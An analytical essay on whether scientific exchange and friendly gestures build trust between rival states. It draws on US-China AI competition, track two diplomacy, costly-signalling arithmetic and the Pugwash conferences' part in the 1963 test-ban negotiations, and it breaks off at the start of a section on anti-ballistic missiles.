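# Can scientific exchange and public demonstrations build trust between rival AI powers?

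## What would show that exchange has changed how a rival state behaves?

Rival states have often let their scientists meet, share data and run joint projects even while their armed forces prepared to fight each other. In the Cold War, American and Soviet physicists discussed missile defence at private conferences, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit before a television audience, and technicians from the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests. Supporters of these exchanges expect them to build trust between governments as well as between participants, and they expect governments that trust each other to handle dangerous technology more carefully. Testing these expectations requires evidence of how states behave.

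Artificial intelligence has made this question pressing again. The United States and China lead the field, and each suspects the other's motives. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, and in the same essay he called for keeping American limits on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute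 for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had argued for concentrating on these two countries because both are among the leaders in AI development and because their relations are so strained that any cooperation may take more effort than it would elsewhere.

### Kinds of contact

Diplomats sort talks between adversaries into tracks. Track one means official talks between governments, such as those that produced the 1972 American-Soviet treaty on missile defences. Track two means unofficial talks between private experts, often including former officials. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians began that way, but officials had taken them over by the time the two sides reached the 1993 accords, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). In track 1.5, serving officials take part in a private capacity. A foreign ministry official might suggest a policy idea at a closed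 meeting to hear how the other side reacts, without committing anyone to it.

In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye (2005) counted as track two only policy discussions whose participants had some access to government, and conceded that this came close to what others called track one and a half. This definition excluded academic conferences and student exchanges. It would also exclude much scientific exchange, since two teams modelling energy demand or studying plasma may not be working on a diplomatic problem. If their work influences a government, it does so less directly.

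Some contact between rivals involves acts more than talk. A confidence-building measure is a step such as a hotline, notification or visit that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons. India and Pakistan, for instance, agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. Verification means checking by measurement or inspection whether a rival is keeping its promises. For example, one state may measure the force of another's underground nuclear explosion to see whether it stayed under an agreed limit. A showcase event is a joint activity staged largely for the public to see. The Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975, with its handshake in orbit, is the standard example.

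### Two rivalries

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, four years after the United States used two against Japan, and for decades each side enlarged its arsenal out of fear of the other. In the early 1970s the two governments deliberately eased tensions, a policy known as détente. They signed their first bilateral agreements limiting strategic nuclear arms in 1972 and expanded scientific cooperation in the same years, but the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing. Détente was already failing when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and relations stayed bad until Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, revived arms control. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and Russia inherited most of its nuclear weapons and laboratories but had too little money to look after them.

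The United States and China compete in AI mainly over chips and models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though in late 2025 President Donald Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong but not leading chip. In September 2026 the American government accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI products through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations "baseless". Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, while many people in the industry described a smaller and shrinking gap, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

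Companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas states built the warheads of the Cold War. Executives as well as ministers may therefore need to accept an idea from a meeting of AI researchers before anyone behaves differently.

### Trust, goodwill and compliance

Trust here means a state's belief that its rival would rather cooperate than exploit the state's cooperation. A government can hold this belief about a country it dislikes, and good relations between the two countries' scientists don't guarantee it.

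Goodwill between individual scientists does not by itself show that a rival state has changed its behaviour. Two physicists who have worked together for ten years may rely on each other completely, but neither decides how many missiles to build. Their friendship matters to the state only if someone who does decide learns of it and takes it as evidence about the other government, not just about one physicist. Kaye makes a related point about the reconciliation of France and Germany after the Second World War, a favourite example of what institutions and dialogue can do. The French first concluded that cooperation served their interests, and warmer feelings came after decades of it. For Kaye, changing people's calculations about cooperation is among the most valuable things dialogue can do, and it can happen even while their opinion of the adversary stays poor.

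Verified compliance also differs from trust. If inspectors count a state's missiles and find the permitted number, its rival learns about the missiles but perhaps nothing about the state's intentions, because the state may have complied only for fear of discovery. Good verification lets two governments make agreements with very little trust between them, so scientists may do more for safety by inventing better ways to inspect than by becoming friends. Verification can also build some trust. A long run of clean inspections is modest evidence of a willing partner. Opening a secret site may be evidence too, because a state willing to cooperate can accept the exposure, while one planning to exploit its rival would usually avoid it. But a treaty that both sides kept under inspection does not prove that they came to trust each other.

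### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every case of exchange between rivals:

1. Did the participants change their views?
2. Did an idea reach officials by a path that someone can trace?
3. Did policy or conduct change?
4. Would it have changed anyway?

The first three resemble the stages in Kaye's later RAND monograph, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), on unofficial dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye looked for a change in participants' thinking, then for the spread of their ideas to a wider constituency, then for a change in security policy, but warned that the stages need not come in that order.

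Changed views are the easiest evidence to find. Organisers held roughly 100 track two events on the Middle East during the 1990s, with about 750 participants, some 200 of them from the military. Few people in the region had known much about arms control before then, but by 2007 RAND could describe a large, well-connected community that did. One Israeli academic told Kaye that the Iranians at such meetings had sounded sincerely afraid of an Israeli attack. But contact can also make people more pessimistic. Another Israeli participant became convinced after meeting a Syrian that the gap between their countries was unbridgeable. Attendance figures and friendly speeches are therefore weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence when someone put a position in writing before the meetings and gave it up afterwards, particularly if giving it up caused trouble at home.

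Psychologists have studied when contact reduces hostility, and *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, lists the favourable conditions: a friendly setting where people can get to know one another, equal status, a shared task that makes them depend on each other, and support from norms and institutions. A joint experiment meets several of these conditions almost by design. But the review covers entrenched conflicts between identity groups, where the attitudes of whole communities are much of the problem. A conflict between nuclear powers, or between AI powers, depends far more on what a small number of officials believe about each other's plans.

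Those officials have to hear of an idea before they can act on it. Practitioners call this step transfer, and USIP lists the usual means, including confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) notes that participants sometimes take an idea into official posts themselves. RAND gives the example of a Pakistani general who joined several dialogues and published a book in favour of cooperative security before becoming his country's ambassador to the United States. In such a case, a historian can trace a named person to a specific post. Senior Iranian advisers gave talks using the language of the Middle East dialogues, but shared vocabulary is weaker evidence because an official can adopt a phrase without believing the idea behind it.

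Good examples of transfer are surprisingly scarce. When Inclusive Peace (2023) asked peace practitioners in two countries for examples, they gave some, but with little detail and often with cynicism about the effect. Part of the difficulty is who attends. Groups with few ties to government think more independently, but officials do not know or trust their members. Canadian Government Executive calls this the "Autonomy Dilemma".

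A change of policy or conduct means that a government adopted, dropped or altered something, such as a doctrine, a budget, a weapon or its practice of sending notifications on time. Signing an agreement and keeping it need separate evidence, since governments break promises. The Indian-Pakistani missile notifications meet this test well, because participants in track two talks had discussed them before the governments put them into practice. The proposal for a Gulf free of weapons of mass destruction meets it less well, because it moved from an unofficial group into official deliberations at the Gulf Cooperation Council and the Arab League but did not become policy there. Kaye concluded for RAND that track two dialogues rarely produce dramatic shifts and that any influence they have on policy tends to be long-term. That is a reasonable expectation, but long-term influence is harder to prove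 because so much else happens over ten or twenty years.

### Would it have changed anyway?

Even if scientists change their minds, brief their ministers and then see the ministers sign a treaty, the exchange may not have caused the treaty. A leader who wants better relations with a rival will grant visas, pay for joint research and open negotiations, all within a year or two. Exchange and agreements then increase together, and they would do so even if the scientists' meetings had no effect. This is reverse causation, in which observers credit exchange for the better relations that produced it.

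Exchange often makes progress when relations are already improving, so it is hard to tell whether it caused the improvement. RAND found that ideas about cooperation spread more easily when official peace processes were moving forward, and that high tension made it harder to get them to officials or the public. Unofficial channels may therefore be hardest to open when states most need them. One track two group promoted a pipeline to carry Iranian gas to Pakistan and India, and the idea moved to the official track when the Indian-Pakistani peace process resumed. The group may well deserve credit for the proposal, but it can hardly take credit for the resumed talks that gave the proposal its chance. Détente raises the same doubt, since the American and Soviet leaders who expanded scientific cooperation in 1972 also wanted an arms agreement.

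Nobody can test what would have happened in 1972 without the scientists, but some evidence is more useful than the rest. If scientists pressed a specific technical idea before their leaders showed any interest, and the leaders later adopted it in recognisable form, there is a decent case that exchange influenced them. That case is weaker if the rival's diplomats were making the same argument in negotiations. Exchanges that continued through a hostile period are especially informative, because a general thaw cannot explain their results, and so are exchanges that prospered just before relations collapsed. Exchange may also have had only a partial effect, since without the scientists a government might have reached a similar agreement several years later, or a worse one at the same time.

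Participants write most of the histories of these exchanges. The meetings are usually confidential, so the people who attended may be the only witnesses, and they have a motive to believe that they spent their time well. Organisers also need to satisfy funders. Kaye complained that the literature on track two was largely positive and overstated its impact, while mainstream scholars of international relations neglected the subject and many policymakers saw few concrete results. Founders Pledge's guide for donors, *Theories of change for track II diplomacy*, criticises public discussions that invoke "building trust" without explaining how trust between participants affects what states do. Better measurement is possible but difficult. Dialogues differ too much for a standard test, according to *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues*, and the interested parties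 want to measure different things, from value for money to the effect on the conflict.

Official accounts can understate an exchange's influence. In one case that RAND describes, Indian policymakers who had attended track two workshops took proposals from outsiders and repackaged them as an Indian initiative. Officials who do that are unlikely to mention the workshop in their memoirs, and a historian who works only from government papers will miss its influence. Historians also can't trace advice that mattered if the government kept few records of it or keeps those records closed. A participant's claim of influence is strongest when it is backed by a document written at the time by someone on the other side who had nothing to gain from the exchange's reputation.

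## When should a state believe a rival's friendly gesture?

A rival government that proposes a joint space flight or invites foreign scientists into one of its laboratories may want to cooperate, or it may want the other side to lower its guard. A gesture is cheap talk if honest and deceitful states can make it with equal ease, so it gives hardly any reason to trust the state more. A costly signal is an act whose risks or sacrifices a state willing to cooperate can accept, but which a state planning to exploit its rival would usually avoid. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, built much of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) around this difference.

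Signalling is one of four ways exchange might change a rival's conduct. A state can also make small concessions and hope the rival reciprocates, experts can give both governments the same ideas, and leaders can build trust in person.

A costly gesture is credible only if it hurts a state that plans to cheat more than one with good intentions. A spacecraft is equally expensive for both, so its expense alone doesn't reveal a government's intentions. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the examples of cutting military investment and buying mainly defensive technology, which both hurt a state that hopes to expand by force much more than one that doesn't.

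### A worked example

Two states are considering a limit on a new weapon. Each can keep to the limit (cooperate) or break it (defect). For the state making the decision, the outcomes have these values:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 4 | −6 |
| State defects | 2 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, or 10p − 6, and defecting is worth 2p, so cooperating has the higher expected value only if p exceeds 0.75. A state can therefore be right to refuse to cooperate even if it prefers mutual cooperation to cheating and believes that its rival probably does too.

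Suppose a trustworthy rival always cooperates, an exploitative one never does, and the state initially thinks the two are equally likely. The rival then makes a gesture that 90% of trustworthy states and 80% of exploitative ones would make. Out of 100 states of each kind, 90 trustworthy and 80 exploitative ones would make it, so the probability that the rival is trustworthy rises from 50% to only about 53% (90 out of 170). A gesture that 60% of trustworthy states and 10% of exploitative ones would make is far more informative. It raises the probability to about 86% (60 out of 70), which is high enough that the state should cooperate.

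Apollo-Soyuz may have been weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because a Soviet government with almost any intentions could enjoy a televised handshake. Letting American technicians measure explosions at a Soviet test site was stronger evidence, because it risked exposing what a cheating government would want to hide. The percentages here are invented. Analysts disagree about them in real cases, and that disagreement is often the main reason they argue over a rival's sincerity.

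Repeated weak gestures help less than one might expect. If a trustworthy state would make a gesture 90% of the time and an exploitative one 80% of the time, ten in a row would raise belief from 0.5 to past 0.75, but only if each were independent evidence. An exploitative state that found one joint flight worth staging would probably stage the next nine, so the later ones would add very little. The starting belief also matters. If a state gives its rival only a 0.2 chance of being trustworthy, the stronger gesture raises that estimate to 0.6, and the state should still refuse.

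Changing the payoffs may be easier than changing the belief. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 1, cooperation would be worthwhile at any belief above about 0.33, and the state could have cooperated at 0.5 without any gesture. But inspection seldom removes the whole risk. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up an entire class of nuclear missiles had elaborate inspections, yet Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, say that making it still meant accepting vulnerability.

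### How big should the first step be?

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that costly signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the model, two states deal with each other twice, and the stakes can differ between the rounds. A betrayed state loses the same amount whichever kind it is. Only an untrustworthy state prefers betraying a partner to cooperating with it, so by cooperating it gives up an opportunity that a trustworthy state would not want.

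If very little is at stake in the first round, an exploitative state may cooperate anyway so that it can cheat when the prize is larger. If too much is at stake, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. In a range between these extremes, trustworthy states cooperate and exploitative ones don't, so each side learns after one round whether the other is trustworthy. Kydd concluded that such a range always exists, however little the states trust each other at first, though deeper mistrust calls for a smaller first step.

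Much scientific exchange probably carries too little risk to show that a state is trustworthy. A government planning to cheat on an arms treaty loses almost nothing by sending a few physicists to a conference.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. They paired the players at random and gave each one payoffs that made either cooperation or exploitation more rewarding. Players knew the odds that a partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three) but not which kind of partner they had. Each pair played two rounds for money, and between rounds the players guessed their partner's type. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice the second-round stakes.

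Kydd correctly predicted the direction of the effects. Benign players made up fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when it was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after middling stakes in the first. But they cooperated far less than his model predicts. With high initial trust and the most favourable stakes, only 54% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. With low initial trust, 60–80% of them failed to do so even at middling stakes.

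Excessive suspicion was part of the problem. Among benign players who had good reason to cooperate in the first round, those who took the risk guessed their partner's type correctly 79% of the time, compared with 65% for those who refused. The players were students with only a dollar or two at stake. Foreign ministers may reason more carefully, but they also have much more to lose. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a rival will believe a gesture just because it should.

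### Concessions in sequence

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had proposed a more patient method in the early 1960s, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a concession in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension and openly invites the rival to respond. It continues the policy for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing at first. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) turned GRIT into rules for a 30-round laboratory game. The rules included some retaliation against players who took advantage, and a real government would surely want that too.

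A series of concessions can be convincing even if each one is small, because a state planning to exploit its rival would not want to keep giving things away. But an exploitative rival may accept every concession and offer nothing back. The state making them has to decide how long to continue, and GRIT has no precise rule for this.

President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. It is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed, because experts from both sides had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments in October 1962.

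Gorbachev, a central figure in Kydd's book, is a better example. In the late 1980s he made dramatic concessions, many of them unilateral, and began to disengage from Eastern Europe. An expansionist leader is unlikely to have done this, and even very suspicious Western observers eventually changed their minds. The release of dissidents and other reforms at home also helped persuade them. Troop withdrawals and political reforms are much harder to fake than enthusiasm for joint research.

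### What the arithmetic leaves out

The worked example treats each state as a single person with a single plan. Real governments contain factions, and their subordinates and allies do not always obey. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives the example of ancient Sparta, which could have misread Athens if a junior Athenian commander or an Athenian ally had acted more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted. Friendly acts can mislead in the same way. A science ministry that welcomes foreign researchers may have no say over the army, and a rival that mistakes the welcome for national policy will feel safer than it should.

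Trustworthy states may also hold back because they fear looking weak. In the example, 40% of them never make the stronger gesture. If the rival declines to make it, belief that the rival is trustworthy falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, though its leaders may only have feared that hardliners at home would call a foreign inspection a surrender. Such fear also makes the gesture less informative. If only 20% of trustworthy states made it, and 10% of exploitative ones still did, it would raise belief to only 0.67.

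Even a trustworthy rival may not cooperate if it doubts the other state. If a state puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.86, cooperation is worthwhile as long as trustworthy rivals always cooperate. If doubts stop them more than one time in eight, the chance that the rival cooperates drops below 0.75 again, and cooperation is no longer worthwhile. Each state therefore needs to trust the other and to believe that the other trusts it.

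*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use arms control talks to gain an advantage. An invitation to talk is therefore weak evidence of cooperative intent, whether it comes from a foreign ministry or an academy of sciences. Scholars nonetheless often take the mere existence of arms control talks as a sign that two states are becoming more cooperative.

### Intentions can change

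Realists argue that states must compete for security because no world government protects them, and many realists doubt that gestures reveal much. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, wrote in 2001 that there is "little room for trust among states", and Wheeler's *Trust as a Path to De-Escalation and Frame-Breaking in International Politics* takes this line as a starting point. Realists also object that intentions can change after any signal. A government may be sincere when it opens its laboratories, then fall in a coup or grow more ambitious as it becomes stronger.

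Suppose a trustworthy rival has a 10% chance each year of turning exploitative and never turns back. A state that starts out 86% confident that its rival is trustworthy should then be 77% confident after one year and 69% confident after two. By the second year, it should stop cooperating unless it has learned something new.

But a state rarely has to decide permanently. It can cooperate for a year, watch what the rival does, and stop if the evidence gets worse. It can also ask for acts whose effects would last even if the rival's intentions changed. Destroying missiles constrains a later government, which would need time to rebuild them, in a way that a handshake in orbit does not. A state that assumes the worst and always defects also gives up the payoff of 4 it could have had with a trustworthy partner.

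Yoder and Haynes call the strictest form of realism incoherent as an account of rational states, because rational states would not ignore informative signals. Their experiment suggests, however, that some people do ignore them. The realist objection is strongest where betrayal would be quick and decisive, because a state that misjudges its rival may get no chance to correct the mistake.

### Experts who supply ideas

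Scientists can influence a rival's policy without proving anything about anyone's intentions. Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem that governments must deal with. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Officials who don't understand a technical problem turn to these experts to explain it, then use the explanation to decide what their country's interests are. If the experts gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, their ideas can outlast the balance of power that first favoured them.

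Haas excluded guesses about other states' intentions from the information these networks provide. Ideas can therefore spread between governments that do not trust each other. For example, two rival governments that learn a chemical is destroying the ozone layer both have a reason to restrict it.

Haas and the other contributors tried to separate the experts' influence from ordinary politics by comparing policymakers over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. These comparisons are better evidence than participants' memories. But G. John Ikenberry's contribution, a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the political struggle. That is a serious limit, because rival weapons programmes are very far from meeting this condition.

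Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, nonetheless applied the idea to nuclear weapons. American scientists and strategists developed theories of arms control, which the American government chose as its basis for negotiating with Moscow. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union and were written into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Adler's experts were an American group made up of several factions that agreed on enough to oppose common rivals. The history is therefore better evidence that expert ideas can change policy than that scientific exchange caused the change, because official negotiators also carried these ideas to the Soviets.

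### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) starts from a weakness in signalling theory. The receiver judges how much the sender gave up or risked, and a leader who already sees the other side as an enemy can explain away almost any signal. Wheeler argues that leaders read each other's peaceful signals accurately once they form a personal bond, usually by meeting face to face. Each must first be able to see that the other may be acting out of fear, and that their own state may have caused it. In the strongest form of this trust, leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

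Of Wheeler's three cases, only the meetings between Gorbachev and the American presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush produced both this kind of trust and an agreement. Even so, Bush kept calculating the risks after a friendly summit at Malta in 1989, and worried that Gorbachev might use force in the Baltic republics. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other when they met at Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders sabotaged the result. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, never met.

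Reviewers pressed Wheeler on whether the bond was necessary or sufficient. In *Roundtable XI-4*, by Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), Janice Gross Stein offered Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Israel as a counterexample. Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, but Stein argued that the visit still gave most senior Israeli leaders an accurate idea of Sadat's intentions and made two years of hard bargaining possible. Wheeler replied that Begin had not taken the visit as proof of peaceful intent and that the peace treaty had required American mediation.

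Stein also pointed to Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un, who said they trusted each other but still failed to agree on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Wheeler answered that it was too early to judge, and that one or both leaders might be faking the bond to win concessions. Friendly words are among the easiest signals to fake, so an outsider needs private records as well as public compliments to judge whether a bond is real.

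Wheeler's theory is about people who can order a change of policy, which scientists usually cannot do. Even so, Keren Yarhi-Milo noted in the same roundtable that the theory does not explain how trust between two leaders spreads to the rest of their governments.

### What evaluations of track two have found

Evaluations of intergroup dialogue have concentrated on the participants. USIP's evidence review describes a survey of research on such dialogue that called for more rigorous evaluation. About a decade later, another group of researchers found that the field still placed heavy emphasis on outcomes for participants.

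In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye compares dialogue in the Middle East and South Asia and examines obstacles including the narrow elites involved, domestic politics and the regional environment. The comparison is informative, but it cannot isolate the effect of dialogue, because the two regions differ in many other ways and the officials and experts who attended were not chosen at random.

Peter Jones had decades of experience in the Middle East, South Asia and elsewhere before he wrote *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, according to *Plainclothes Diplomats* (Bell, 2016). His book set out to "demystify" unofficial talks, known as track two, for the officials who have to deal with them. Such experience is good evidence of how dialogues work but doesn't reliably show what would have happened without them. Stephen Del Rosso of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, praised the book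 but called track two "impervious to standard metrics of program evaluation".

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, was often wary of track two diplomacy, fearing it would interfere with official diplomacy and confuse foreign governments about the American position. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he recalled that more than once he had a foreign government told that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative. An evaluator who interviews only the participants can easily miss these problems.

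Drawing on interviews, a workshop at Princeton University considered the prospects for evaluating track two and recommended it to American policymakers as an additional tool in the Middle East. In a stronger study, researchers would record people's views before a dialogue, offer places by lottery, and later compare those who attended with those who did not. They would also ask officials who had never met the organisers whether any of the ideas had reached them. This could show whether meetings change participants and whether participants pass on what they learn. But there are too few rival great powers to run the same experiment on states, so evidence about how states behave has to come from history.

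## Did the Pugwash conferences change nuclear policy?

The Pugwash Conferences brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear weapons in private. Their supporters credit them with a part in two treaties: the 1963 ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, and the 1972 limits on missile defences. The case that they influenced the 1972 treaty is stronger, but it depends on what happened inside the Soviet government after 1967, and many of the records that could settle it are still secret.

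### From a manifesto to a conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with far more force than expected and dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew fell ill and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the accident made fallout a worldwide political issue, and that scientists who doubted official assurances about it began to organise. In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war with ten other signatories, including Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. Ten of the eleven had won or would later win a Nobel Prize, but only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a Communist country. They urged scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger.

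Russell wanted the meeting to look politically neutral, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who helped him write the manifesto and plan the conference, led a Communist-run federation of scientific workers. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village where the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton had an estate. Eaton paid for the meeting, but the organisers later broke with him because many Americans considered his anti-war campaigning pro-Soviet. By 1962 the annual conference had 175 participants from 25 countries.

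After Stalin died in 1953, his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, relaxed some controls on contact with foreigners, which made these exchanges easier. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied Pugwash's influence in Moscow, calls this thaw a political precondition for the scientists' dialogue. Some of the later improvement in relations may therefore have come from the thaw rather than from the conferences.

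### Private talks under state supervision

A small committee chose whom to invite, and participants were supposed to speak only for themselves. They debated in private, then published a statement of their main findings without a full record of who said what. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation from London, wrote in 1967 that it let people air ideas unofficially before governments took them up.

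Soviet participants had much less freedom than this suggests. Communist countries sent delegations that were in effect official, and in 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always counted as a non-governmental organisation. The published statements can't show whether a Soviet delegate who agreed with an American proposal found it persuasive or whether his government had decided to accept it before he left home.

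Western governments took an interest too. Kraft and colleagues ask how closely Western participants worked with government agencies, and cite research showing that intelligence gathering played a role in other scientific exchanges of the 1950s. Some of Pugwash's critics worried instead that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control were unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy.

A meeting in Moscow in December 1967 shows how supervision worked. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, chaired the American side of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, a smaller offshoot of Pugwash. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, he took over in 1963 with money from the Ford Foundation, and the group first met Soviet scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for two weeks in June 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the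 Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged Soviet cooperation.

The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* reads in places like the guest list for an official negotiation. The Soviet speakers included Aleksandr Shchukin, a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. A first deputy defence minister, a General Staff officer and a KGB colonel were among the observers. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. The American group had discussed the trip with government officials beforehand. Almost all members of a Russian studies group thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviets into official talks, according to notes published by the National Security Archive (1967).

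Supervision made such meetings weaker evidence that anyone had changed his mind, but it helped ideas reach the government. An argument that Doty's group made to Shchukin had already reached a senior military official. But reaching officials did not guarantee that an argument would change policy. Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons in 1964, yet the Soviet government later ran a vast secret germ weapons programme in breach of an international ban.

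### The sealed stations and the test ban

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but the tremors from a small underground test can look much like an earthquake's. Negotiators who wanted to ban all tests therefore spent years arguing about inspections. The Americans and British wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and Soviet officials suspected that the visitors would spy.

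Sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", offered a way to narrow the disagreement. Each station would record ground movements, and an international authority would collect the sealed equipment at intervals and analyse the records. If the records helped identify more tremors as earthquakes, foreigners would have fewer reasons to visit.

Scientists could also reach Khrushchev outside Pugwash. On 2 December 1961 the American chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the 1955 manifesto, wrote to him during a visit to Moscow. Pauling suggested inviting American and British scientists, especially seismologists, to work with Soviet colleagues (Oregon State University, 1961).

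At the Pugwash conference of September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists issued a statement outlining a large network of automatic stations. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed posts and inspections. But the statement gave the Americans a detailed scheme with Soviet scientists' names on it.

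Officials took up the idea within weeks. In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they would bring a test ban nearer. A newspaper report of his remarks, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, credited the idea to the six scientists. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and offered to accept automatic stations. In January he agreed to move two of them to suit the Americans, according to a note published with Kennedy's reply.

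The scientists had proposed a large network of stations, but Khrushchev offered only three for the whole Soviet Union. On the day he wrote to Kennedy, a British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

The two governments nonetheless discussed the stations seriously. On 16 January 1963 William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, made suggestions for automatic stations on American soil, and a Soviet diplomat gave him a list of 73 permanent Soviet seismic stations. The Soviet government was willing to send data from some or all of these to an international centre, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

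The talks then stalled over the number of inspections. The Americans wanted eight to ten a year, though press reports hinted that they might accept fewer. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* reports that a Soviet diplomat read out a memorandum that month in which Khrushchev set a maximum of two or three stations and two or three inspections. The Soviet side also denied that science could determine how many inspections a treaty needed. Scientists could estimate how many tremors the stations would leave unexplained, but the number of inspections also depended on how much risk of cheating politicians decided to accept.

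In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a complete test ban and signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests. They could detect tests in the atmosphere without seismometers on Soviet territory, so they did not need the black boxes. American scientists did not install seismic stations near a Soviet test site until 1986.

The black boxes do well on the second of the four tests, whether an idea reached officials by a traceable path. Khrushchev offered the boxes about three months after the scientists' statement, and people credited the scientists before anyone knew how the negotiations would end. The evidence that the scientists changed their views is weaker, because the three Soviet signatories may have had their government's approval from the start. On the third test, whether policy changed, Khrushchev made a new offer, but neither government had to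 carry it out.

The ban itself would probably have happened anyway. In August 1962, before the scientists issued their statement, the American and British governments had already proposed a treaty that would still allow underground tests. Khrushchev rejected that kind of treaty in 1962 and accepted it in 1963. The black boxes can't explain why he changed his position, because they were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty didn't ban.

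Pugwash may have helped more generally by adding to public fear of fallout, which was a strong reason to stop testing in the atmosphere. Kraft and colleagues describe it as an important early forum in which scientists shared data on fallout. But newspapers, protest movements and governments' own scientists were spreading the same alarm, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash added.

### Why a defence can speed up an arms race

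Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to protect cities by shooting down incoming warheads. The American scientists' case for banning them started from deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if enough of its rival's weapons would survive to hit back.

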